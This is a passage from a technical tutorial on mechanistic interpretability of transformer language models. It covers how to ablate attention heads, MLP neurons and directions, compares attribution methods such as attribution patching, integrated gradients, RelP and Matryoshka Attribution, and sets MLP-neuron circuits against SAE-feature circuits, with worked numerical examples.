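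A head produces a separate vector at every token position, so the researcher must also decide at which positions to replace it. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts containing long runs of the symbols B and C and measured how the number of Bs shifted its output between two answer words. Ablating 1 to 12 selected heads at the last token removed 65.5% to 91.6% of this effect. Ablating selected heads only at the symbol positions removed 0.1% to 5.9%. They had chosen the heads for their effect at the last token, so a gap was expected, but someone who ablated only at the symbols would have concluded that the heads had almost no effect.

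The first position should be handled separately if it holds the same padding token in every prompt. Li and Janson leave it untouched because its value carries no information about the input and heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant. Zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the task.

### MLP neurons

Neuron i adds h_i w_i to the output of its MLP block, where h_i is its activation and w_i its output vector. To ablate it, the researcher sets h_i to some value c just before the output projection, which changes the block's output by (c − h_i) w_i. This usually changes every coordinate of the output.

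Many recent models have gated MLPs, in which each hidden activation is a product σ(u_i) v_i of two quantities computed from the residual stream. Ablating a neuron means replacing the whole product, which can be done by hooking the input to the output projection. If a researcher instead hooks the activation function and replaces only σ(u_i) with its average, the neuron still passes on information because v_i varies with the input.

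The main error with neurons, as with heads, is editing the output after the projection. Each coordinate of the MLP's output is a sum of contributions from all the neurons in the block. There are also fewer output coordinates than neurons, and they are axes of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

People use the word "neuron" for both an MLP's hidden activations and its output coordinates. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a software library that can score either. Its "neuron-level" analysis scores output coordinates by default, because this takes less compute and gives MLPs the same width as attention layers. The user must change a setting to score hidden activations, which Seth and colleagues agree are what most researchers mean by MLP neurons. Mueller and colleagues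 call any single dimension of any hidden vector a neuron, and *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* uses the word for one output dimension of an attention head.

Two papers on "neurons" may therefore study different units, and the choice of unit affects how small a circuit can be. If a paper doesn't specify the hook point, you can often infer it from the number of units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, which matches the number of hidden activations (26 layers × 9,216). The model has only 59,904 MLP output coordinates (26 × 2,304).

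### Directions

Let x be the stream vector at some point in the model and v a vector of length 1. The projection of x onto v is the dot product x·v. To set it to a chosen value c and leave the rest of x alone, compute

x′ = x − (x·v)v + cv

For example, take x = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Zero ablation subtracts 2.6v = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). To set the projection to c = 1 instead, we add v back and get (2.04, −0.28). Both coordinates change in each case, although we ablate only one direction. For mean ablation, c is the projection of the average stream vector onto v.

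The formula fails if v does not have length 1. For example, (0.3, 0.4) points the same way but has length 0.5. With this vector, the dot product is 1.3 and the result is (2.61, 0.48). The result's projection onto the true unit vector is 1.95, so three quarters of the original 2.6 remains, and the direction will look less important than it is.

Removing several directions one after another can also go wrong, because the second removal partly undoes the first unless the directions are at right angles. For example, removing (1, 0) from x leaves (0, 1), but then removing v = (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a nonzero first coordinate. Removing perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space avoids this problem.

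Ablating an SAE feature is different from ablating its direction. Li and Subramani write the stream vector as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error term, hold the error fixed, and set one feature's activation to zero. This subtracts only that feature's contribution. If the feature along v has activation 2 in our example, the result is x − 2v = (1.8, −0.6), which still has a projection of 0.6 onto v. Some projection can remain because other features and the error term can have components along v.

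#### Layer and position

A head or a neuron belongs to one layer, whereas the residual stream carries a direction through all of them. Ablating v after layer 6 removes what the embedding and the first six layers wrote along v. Earlier heads may already have read that information and written it elsewhere, and later layers may write along v again. The result also depends on the token position and on whether the ablation comes before or after the layer's MLP. One therefore has to state where v was ablated, for example "v at the last token, after the MLP of layer 6". To keep v out of the stream altogether, one has to repeat the ablation after every block that writes to it.

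Normalisation also complicates ablation, because the model rescales the vector to a standard size before each block reads the stream. In the example, zero ablation shortens x from 3.16 to 1.80, so after rescaling, the part of x that the ablation was meant to leave alone is 1.76 times as large as before. A single direction among hundreds usually accounts for much less of the length, but the components along a few directions can be very large. Ablating heads can have the same effect, which Gong and colleagues count among the known causes of self-repair.

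### The replacement value

Even with the hook in the right place, the result depends on the value that replaces the activation. In a 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, zero-ablating one head in layer 12 lowered the activation of an SAE feature for repeated words by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The ranking of heads also changed, with another head in the layer going from almost no effect under zero ablation to the largest effect, +14%, under mean ablation. These figures come from a single run, so the exact sizes may not replicate.

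I don't think we can conclude that zero ablation was misleading or that the head does not drive the feature, because the average came from the test prompts, all of which contained a repeated token.

Suppose a head adds 4 to the feature on every prompt with repetition and nothing elsewhere. Zero ablation removes the 4, but mean ablation over those prompts replaces it with their average, which is also 4, so the head appears to do nothing. An average over ordinary text would be close to 0 and give much the same result as zero ablation. A fair comparison would use a reference set without repetition, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names.

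The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less for whole circuits. Li and Subramani used both methods to ablate circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. Some of this agreement may arise because removing a large circuit can ruin the model's accuracy whatever replaces it. The two methods could still rank single units differently.

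#### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation replaces these conventions with an explicit criterion. For a unit A, Li and Janson use the constant

a* = argmin_a E[ KL( M(X) ‖ M_A(X, a) ) ]

Here M(X) is the full model's predicted distribution for input X, and M_A(X, a) is its prediction with the unit set to a. The KL divergence measures how far M_A(X, a) is from M(X), and E averages over the task's inputs. They start with a at the unit's mean for each token position and improve it by gradient descent. For a head, they train the 64 numbers before the output projection rather than the 768 after it, because a constant chosen after the projection could write to parts of the residual stream that the head cannot reach. For a direction, only the number c needs training.

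On average, a random replacement does at least as much damage as the best constant, because its expected damage is an average over the constants that could be drawn, and an average is never below the smallest value in it.

Li and Janson give an example of what this avoids. A model has two possible inputs, is certain of a different answer for each, and relies on a single unit to tell them apart. If the ablation only deletes the information, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the unit's value from the other input instead makes the model certain of the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite. The mean would be the best constant if everything after the unit were linear and the loss were squared error, but later layers are far from linear.

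Optimal ablation can also miss a unit's contribution when that contribution is the same for every input. The trained constant carries no information about which input the model has received, but it can supply anything that all the task's inputs have in common. If a head only signals that some name comes next, and every prompt calls for a name, the constant can replace that signal and the head will score near zero. A low score therefore means only that the unit conveys nothing the model needs to tell these inputs apart. Training the constant also takes a lot of compute, and Mueller and colleagues found the full method impractical for larger models.

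Researchers should use the same ablation value to find a circuit and to test it, or state the mismatch. Mueller and colleagues tested circuits with counterfactual ablation and measured their distance from perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, while those found with mean and optimal ablation scored 0.29 and 0.30 (0 is best). In Qwen 2.5, the three scores were much closer, between 0.15 and 0.18.

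### Checklist

- For a head, edit the input to the attention output projection. Confirm that only the intended slice changes and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.
- For a neuron, edit the input to the MLP's output projection, and report the number of units per layer.
- For a direction, check that v has length 1, and name the layer, the point within the layer and the token positions.
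- With grouped-query attention, specify whether "head" means a query head or a key/value head.
- Take averages over inputs that lack the information under study, and repeat the main result with a second replacement value.
- Use log-probability or the logit difference if accuracy is near 0% or 100%.
- Choose units on one set of examples, test them on another, and compare them with random units from the same layers.

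## Attribution methods that apply to any unit

Every head, neuron and direction has a value that depends on the input, and the model's output is a differentiable function of that value. Several scoring methods require only these two properties, so they apply to all three kinds of unit. The methods differ in how much compute they take and in how they treat units that can substitute for one another.

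Let u be a unit's value on the original input and u′ the value that replaces it, which may be zero, an average or the unit's value on a counterfactual input. For a head, u is the vector that enters the output projection. For a neuron or a direction, u is a single number. Let m be the metric, such as the logit difference.

A toy model with two redundant units illustrates the differences. Let m = min(1, a + b), where a = b = 1 on the original input and ablation sets a unit to 0. Ablating either unit alone leaves m at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. Two heads that each copy "Mary" to the output would behave roughly like this if one copy were enough.

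### Exact patching

Exact patching is ablation of one unit at a time, scored here so that a useful unit comes out positive:

score(u) = m(original run) − m(run with u replaced by u′)

The method involves no approximation, but it needs a separate forward pass for every unit, and Mueller and colleagues could not run it on edges in their larger models.

In the toy model, ablating a leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so a scores 0, and b scores 0 for the same reason. A researcher who trusted these scores would discard both units and lose the whole behaviour.

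Patching can also go in the other direction, starting from the ablated model and restoring one unit at a time. Restoring either a or b alone raises m from 0 to 1, so each scores 1, although together they account for a change of only 1. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes the difference this way: ablation tests which units are necessary, and restoration tests which are sufficient. Ablation finds both units if the behaviour needs both (A and B), but misses them if either is enough (A or B). Restoration misses them in the first case and finds them in the second.

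### Attribution patching

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast estimate of exact patching. It treats the model as if it were linear near the original input:

score(u) ≈ (u − u′) · ∂m/∂u

The researcher runs the model on the original input and on the counterfactual, storing the activations each time. One backward pass from m on the original input then gives the gradient for every activation, so each further score takes only a multiplication and a sum. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that this scores every head at every position about 30,000 times faster than exact patching.

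The same stored gradient can also be used to score directions. If g is the gradient of m with respect to the stream vector x, a direction v of length 1 has the score ((x − x′)·v)(g·v). With x = (3, 1), x′ = (1, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (0.5, −1), the score is 1.2 × (−0.5) = −0.6. A researcher can score thousands of candidate directions this way without running the model again.

Because the estimate is linear, scores within a layer add up. An MLP block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, so a block whose neurons score +2 and −2 scores 0. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because an earlier unit's score already includes its effect through later units.

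The edge version estimates the effect of one node's output on one later node's input:

score(A → B) ≈ (A's output − A's counterfactual output) · ∂m/∂(B's input)

B's input can also be just the query, key or value input of a head. The three passes already compute both factors, so each edge takes only one more dot product.

In the toy model, a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in a or b has no effect. The gradient is therefore 0, and both units score 0. Exact patching also gives both units 0, so the scores are not an approximation error. Estimating single ablations more accurately will not reveal redundant units, because exact single ablations don't reveal them either.

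#### When the estimate is wrong

In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching agreed well with exact patching for head outputs but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. Later layers normalise the stream before reading it, so the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the stream. Attribution patching uses a linear estimate, which is reliable only for small changes, and replacing the entire stream at one position is a very large change.

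*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations where the method gives an important unit a low score. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head's attention scores for two positions are 5 and 0, so the first position gets a weight of 0.993. If patching a key lowers the first score by 10, the weight falls to 0.007, but the estimate from the gradient at the starting point is a fall of only 0.07. The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly when patching queries and keys, and to use the gradient only for the steps after the softmax.

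The other situation is cancellation, where a unit's effects along different paths offset each other. If a unit raises the metric by 1.0 along one path and lowers it by 0.9 along another, a 10% error in the first number is enough to hide the net effect. Randomly dropping parts of the gradient during the backward pass makes the effects cancel less completely. Nanda considers such misses more serious than false alarms because the method is meant to produce a list of candidates for exact patching. A false alarm adds one unnecessary check, whereas a unit that scored zero is never checked at all.

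A more general account comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. With δ = u′ − u, the change in m is

m(u + δ) − m(u) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to u. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One might expect the error to come from the nonlinearity at the unit itself, such as a neuron's activation function, but most of it comes from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, which is far worse than no correction.

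Zhang and Wang propose using the ratio R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|) to flag attribution patching scores that may be inaccurate. In one model, flagging every unit with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the scores that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged scores were off by that much. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate usually made it more accurate. For example, one duplicate token head in the indirect object identification circuit ranks 7th under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. But the correction can overshoot when the change δ is too large. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error for the top five heads from 22% to 47%, and Zhang and Wang had to divide δ into several smaller steps.

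The correction may not save compute, because both it and R require δᵀHδ, which takes at least one extra backward pass per unit. Exact patching takes one forward pass per unit and has no error, so it seems the better check for a short list of doubtful heads.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient in the toy model is 0 at a = b = 1 but nonzero at some other points. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a path from the replacement to the original. Versions of the method differ in what changes along the path.

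In the input-path version, the token embeddings move. If x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and the counterfactual input, then with Z steps

score(u) ≈ (u − u′) · (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂m/∂u, evaluated at the input x′ + (i/Z)(x − x′)

where i runs from 1 to Z. All the units change together because they all respond to the input, so Z backward passes are enough to score every unit in the model. With Z = 1 this is attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues use Z = 5.

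In the toy model, let a = b = t, with t rising from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to a is 1 until t = 0.5, where the sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so each unit scores 0.5 and the scores add up to the total effect of 1. With only five steps, the gradient is 1 at two points (t = 0.2 and t = 0.4) and 0 at the other three, so each unit would score 0.4.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in this formula. A unit inside the model generally doesn't move in a straight line when the input does. For example, if the unit is u = x² and the metric is m = u², moving x from 0 to 1 changes the metric by 1, but the formula gives 2/3. Conductance instead multiplies each gradient by the change in u over that step, which gives the right total. The two versions agreed closely on the benchmark tasks.

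The activation-path version moves the unit's own value and leaves the input alone:

score(u) = (u − u′) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂u dα, evaluated at u′ + α(u − u′)

If only one unit moves, the integral adds up all the small changes in m between u′ and u, so the score is exactly the effect of replacing that unit. In the toy model, a moves from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, so the sum never drops below the cap and a scores 0. Integrating one unit at a time gives the same score as exact patching but takes many times the compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrating each head separately, with ten steps, would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with 8 billion parameters.

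Mueller and colleagues report that the activation-path version needs fewer passes, Z per layer, which implies that all the units in a layer move together. In that case, a redundant unit's score depends on whether its partner is in the same layer. Units a and b score 0.5 each if they share a layer, because they move together, but 0 each if they are in different layers, because each moves while the other stays in place. This is a practical concern because the three name movers in GPT-2 small are spread over two layers.

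Integrated gradients along the joint path detects redundant units, but can't distinguish them from units that must all be present for the behaviour to occur. The table compares the toy model with max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both units are present.

| Score for each unit | Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | Both needed: max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, ablate one | 0 | 1 |
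| Exact patching, restore one | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both move | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, one moves | 0 | 1 |

If two units have high scores along the joint path, it is therefore worth ablating each one alone and then both together to find out which case applies.

### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

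score(u) = (u − u′) · ρ

To compute ρ, the researcher runs the model normally, then runs a backward pass that replaces the nonlinear operations with simpler ones. The replacement rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods for distributing credit for an output backwards through a network.

| Operation | What the backward pass treats as constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides x by its size | The size |
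| Activation function of the form x·σ(x) | The factor σ(x) |
| Attention, a weighted sum of values | The attention weights |
| Product of two computed quantities, as in a gated MLP | Half of the product |

The last rule prevents double counting. If p = 2 and q = 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for p and 3 × 2 = 6 for q, a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each factor, so the total is 6, equal to the product.

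The rules for products and activation functions give the same result as applying integrated gradients to that one operation with a zero baseline. For an activation function, σ(x) is the average slope between 0 and x, which is less erratic than the slope at x. This may be part of why RelP does better than attribution patching, although both use two forward passes and one backward pass. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. However, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the outputs of whole layers, and the gains were smaller for attention.

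Arora and colleagues applied the method to single MLP neurons, where it needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. They also used it without counterfactual inputs by setting u′ to zero, which reduces the score to u · ρ.

RelP's scores for the toy model depend on how the network computes the minimum. A network might compute it as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. On the original input, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the backward pass treats it as multiplication by 0 and both units score 0. If a single operation turned the sum 2 into 1, the natural rule would treat it as multiplication by ½, and each unit would score 0.5. Integrated gradients along the joint path gives 0.5 in both cases. Users of RelP also have to choose suitable rules for each new architecture.

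### Credit that flows through queries and keys

Freezing attention has a larger drawback. If the attention weights are constants, the attribution includes an earlier unit's effect on what a head copies but omits its effect, through the queries and keys, on which positions the head attends to.

In the Mary and John circuit, the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, so RelP gives them no credit for this effect. The duplicate token and induction heads also lose credit, because they work through the S-inhibition heads. RelP would probably find the name movers but miss much of the circuit upstream of them.

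Some related methods pass the credit back through attention. AttnLRP applies the half rule to the product of queries and keys and again to the product of attention weights and values. GIM also computes the gradient of the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the attention weights so that saturated attention still passes some gradient back. Neither change guarantees better scores for individual units. Zhang and Wang found that GIM's estimates for single heads were worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They add that GIM was designed to find faithful circuits, which is a different goal from scoring single heads accurately.

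#### Query-key attribution

Anthropic's researchers had the same problem with attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another, because these graphs also froze attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph showed that the model copied the name, through a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but did not explain why the model attended to that token.

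Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover the missing part by splitting up the attention score x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where q is the query position, k the key position and W_QK the product of the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder writes each stream vector as a sum of feature directions v, each multiplied by its activation f, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out gives

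attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ fⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

where i runs over the features at the query position and j over those at the key position. With 3 active features on one side and 4 on the other, there are 12 feature pairs, and the researcher lists them by size.

The method also has to identify which heads to examine. A feature s in one layer can influence a feature t in the next through several heads. The share that goes through head h is

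f_s f_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) · A_h

where W_O and W_V are the head's output and value matrices and A_h is its attention weight from t's position to s's position. Kamath and colleagues call this the head loading. The researcher finds the heads with large loadings on a connection and then looks at the feature pairs behind their attention scores.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, these heads responded to features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the "Sally" position. When the researchers removed those features from the keys of the chosen heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

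The method explains attention scores but not attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to "Sally" because its score there is high or because its scores elsewhere are low. The feature pairs for the other positions are available, but a person has to look through them. The split into feature pairs also depends on the autoencoder, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct ends up in the error terms.

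The terms in the split can also be the outputs of earlier heads and MLP blocks instead of SAE features, as in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026). The paper's method, UNPACK, works backwards from the answer without gradients and divides each head's credit equally among its queries, keys and values. In GPT-2 small, it recovered three connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, including the one from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries.

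The equal thirds are a convention, and this credit is not the same as a causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, including control prompts without a repeated name, where the heads in the known circuit lost much of their credit. Running the same attribution on a control prompt is therefore a useful check.

### Mask learning

The methods so far calculate a score for each unit from a fixed formula. Mask learning instead trains a number α between 0 and 1 for each unit, which determines how much of the unit's value to keep:

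new value = α·u + (1 − α)·u′

The researcher runs the model with all the masks applied and measures how much its predictions differ from those of the full model. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to reduce this difference plus a penalty on the sum of the masks. The penalty pushes the masks towards 0 for units that have little effect on the predictions. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the units whose masks are 1 form the circuit.

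This approach ablates many units at once, so it can account for how they interact. Mueller and colleagues note that exact patching and its approximations can't do this.

In the toy model, the metric m is min(1, α_a + α_b), and a small penalty pushes the sum of the masks down to 1. The masks (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are then equally good. Each of the first two gives a minimal circuit of one unit but doesn't show that the other unit could replace it. With the third, keeping only units with masks above 0.5 removes both, and m falls to 0. Some methods therefore add noise during training that pushes masks to exactly 0 or 1.

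Mask learning takes thousands of training steps, and the results depend on the learning rate and the size of the penalty. A larger penalty gives a smaller circuit, so producing circuits of ten different sizes takes ten training runs.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues published *Matryoshka Attribution* in September 2026 to remove the penalty and the repeated training. It ranked first on MIB's leaderboard for finding circuits. The name refers to Russian dolls, because a single run yields circuits of every size, each containing all the smaller ones. For N units, the algorithm is:

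1. Give every unit a score s of 0.
2. Pick an input pair and a random budget k between 1 and N − 1.
3. Turn the scores into masks, α = σ(s + c), where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Choose the offset c, which is the same for all units, so that the masks add up to k.
4. Run the model on the original input, replacing each unit's value with α·u + (1 − α)·u′. Here u is what the unit computes from its inputs in this run, which the masks on earlier units may already have changed.
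5. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, run a backward pass to the scores, and update them.
6. Return to step 2 with a new budget and input pair.

Step 3 is called a sigmoid top-k. Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −1. For k = 1, the offset is about −1.24 and the masks are 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. For k = 2, the offset is about 0.64 and the masks are 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41. Every mask grows with k and the order never changes, so the circuits are nested. When k is small, a unit keeps most of its value only if it outranks nearly all the others, so training gives the most useful units the highest scores.

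#### The first step

At the start all the scores are equal, so every mask equals t = k/N. Every unit is then a fraction t of the way from its replacement value u′ to its original value u, as at a point on the joint path of integrated gradients. Slightly raising one mask changes the metric m at a rate of (u − u′) · ∂m/∂u, which is the attribution patching formula evaluated at that point. Since the budget k is random, averaging over it means averaging this effect along the path.

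Suppose we add a third unit d to the toy model that has no effect on m. If k = 1, every mask is 1/3 and a + b = 2/3, which is below the cap, so the effects are 1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for d. The update subtracts the average effect, 2/3, because the masks must still add up to k, and multiplies the result by t(1 − t) = 2/9, the slope of σ. With a learning rate of 1, the scores of a and b rise to 2/27 and the score of d falls to −4/27. If k = 2, then a + b = 4/3, which is above the cap, so the gradient is 0 and the scores don't change. Attribution patching would give all three units a score of 0, while Matryoshka Attribution ranks the two redundant units above the useless one after one step with k = 1.

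*Matryoshka Attribution* proves that the expected first update is proportional to integrated gradients minus its average over all units, with each point t on the path weighted by 6t(1 − t), which is largest in the middle. Drawing small budgets more often changes the weight to 2(1 − t), which is largest where the model is almost fully ablated. The match with ordinary integrated gradients is not exact, because units recompute their values from altered inputs, so those values don't change in a straight line.

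After the first step, the units' scores differ, and the method no longer matches integrated gradients. High-ranking units keep more of their original values than low-ranking ones, so each gradient measures what a unit adds to the current best circuit.

Training takes one backward pass per step, with 500 steps for heads and MLP blocks and 5,000 for neurons. Training older mask methods at a range of circuit sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

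The scores are meaningful only as a ranking. Adding 10 to every score changes the offset but not the masks, so a score of 3 in one run can't be compared with a score of 3 in another. Zero has no special meaning either. The useless unit d got a negative score, and so would a unit that works against the right answer, such as a negative name mover. A researcher still has to ablate a low-ranking unit to find out whether it is harmful or irrelevant.

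### What "unit-agnostic" promises

People call these methods unit-agnostic because the formula is the same for a head, a neuron and a direction. One program can therefore score all three using the same metric and counterfactual inputs.

The scores can be more accurate for some kinds of unit than for others. The error of attribution patching depends on how much the replacement changes the unit's activation and on how nonlinearly the rest of the network responds. Both can differ between a head, which contributes a whole vector, and a neuron, which contributes one number. RelP's error depends on how much of a unit's effect passes through the attention weights that RelP freezes.

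Even a trained method may need new settings for a new kind of unit. Matryoshka Attribution normally uses the optimiser Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant. With the usual constant of 10⁻⁸, the first update depends on little more than the gradient's sign, because its size almost cancels out. This did no harm when the units were heads and whole MLP blocks, but for single neurons the method did worse than with plain gradient descent until the researchers raised the constant to 0.01.

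## MLP neurons as units

Researchers long kept MLP neurons out of circuits because many are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, but according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of them (less than 2%) captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation. Some of the failures may be due to GPT-4's limitations.

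One proposed cause of individual neurons responding to mixtures of features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* gives this as the reason for training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the directions, and Marks and colleagues built their circuits from SAE features for similar reasons.

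A circuit might contain only a few neurons, but those neurons might still be hard to interpret because each does something else on other inputs. The agreement experiments of Arora and colleagues mainly concern circuit size.

### Hidden activations and MLP outputs

Arora and colleagues point out that in earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features, "neurons" usually meant the coordinates of an MLP's output. They used the hidden activations instead, because these have a privileged basis.

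An MLP's hidden coordinates are not interchangeable with other axes, because applying the activation function along different axes changes what the MLP computes. Suppose an MLP has two hidden entries with values (3, −1) and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. The result is (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (2.83, 1.41). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). This does not apply to the MLP's output, which is just added to the residual stream.

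The choice between hidden activations and output coordinates also affects how many nodes a circuit needs. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, and its output vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). After a plural subject, the neuron adds (2, −2, 2, 2) to the residual stream. A circuit of hidden activations can capture this difference with one node, while a circuit of output coordinates needs four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP output has 4,096 coordinates, and a neuron generally writes to all of them.

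A privileged basis makes a neuron more likely than an arbitrary direction to correspond to a concept as simple as "plural subject", but it doesn't guarantee that any neuron will. The size of neuron circuits therefore has to be measured.

### The agreement experiment

Arora and colleagues measured it on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. Each task gives the model the start of a sentence and tests whether it predicts the right form of the next verb.

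| Task | Start of the sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The counterfactual sentence changes the number of the relevant noun, for example from "parents" to "parent". For each task, the researchers scored the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They used the logit difference between the two verb forms as the metric. To build a circuit of a given size, they kept the highest-scoring nodes and mean-ablated the rest.

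The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. Every neuron counts as a separate node at each token position, so there are about 2.3 million nodes for the five words of "The secretaries near the cars".

With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP, which uses a simplified backward pass, closed the remaining gap. With RelP, about 200 nodes, less than 0.01% of the total in the example, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

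The factor of 100 appeared again in Gemma 2 2B, and hidden activations also gave much smaller circuits than outputs in Gemma 2 9B. Part of the reason is that the scores of hidden activations had more extreme values, so a few top nodes accounted for more of the total effect. The top output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the top neurons were spread through the model. A circuit of output coordinates may therefore show mostly how the model writes the verb, and little about how it detects the subject's number.

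The figure of 200 can count the same neuron several times, since one neuron in layer 19 is among the top nodes at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". More importantly, the nodes are all MLP neurons, so the test shows that 200 are enough with every attention head still working. The information that "secretaries" is plural has to reach the end of the sentence, and only attention can move it there.

### Neurons against SAE features

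Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice of treating an SAE's error term at each layer and position as a node, which joins the circuit if its score is high enough. For the residual stream or an MLP output, this error term is a vector of 4,096 numbers, yet it counts as one node, the same as a single feature. A neuron circuit has no error nodes because its units are the model's own hidden activations. Counting nodes this way favours the SAEs, but neurons still matched them.

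The result depends on the particular SAEs, and better ones might give smaller circuits. Making the SAEs wider does not seem to help much. In Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 65,000 features gave circuits of similar size to those from SAEs with about 16,000.

The comparison does not measure how easy the nodes are to interpret. Arora and colleagues examined this separately in a 500-node circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. At the noun and the preposition, they found mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to the grammatical number of a noun. At the last word, they found mostly late-layer neurons that respond to the number of a verb. One neuron in layer 17, for example, fires on plural nouns in several languages, including acronyms such as the English "EVs".

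They had to read the texts that activate these neurons most to see this. The automatic description of the layer 17 neuron mentions words for qualities or categories, and does not mention plurals when the activation is positive. Other descriptions in the circuit concern production processes in the chemical industry or the word "Times". These neurons may be polysemantic, or the descriptions may be bad. Either way, it would be hard to tell from the descriptions alone that this circuit handles agreement.

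### Unpaired sentences and edges

Because most text has no matching counterfactual, Arora and colleagues repeated the scoring with only the original sentences. Hidden activations again gave much smaller circuits than the other choices of unit, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. The conclusion held whether they tested the circuits with mean or zero ablation.

This is a useful step towards ordinary text, but the test still relies on a template. The metric compares "have" with "has", so the researcher must know both candidate answers in advance.

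To find the edges between neurons, the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and gave each pair a score they call attribution flow. Suppose a later neuron has an activation of 2 and an attribution score of 0.6, and an earlier neuron contributes 0.5 of that 2. That is a quarter of the activation, so the flow is a quarter of the attribution score, or 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

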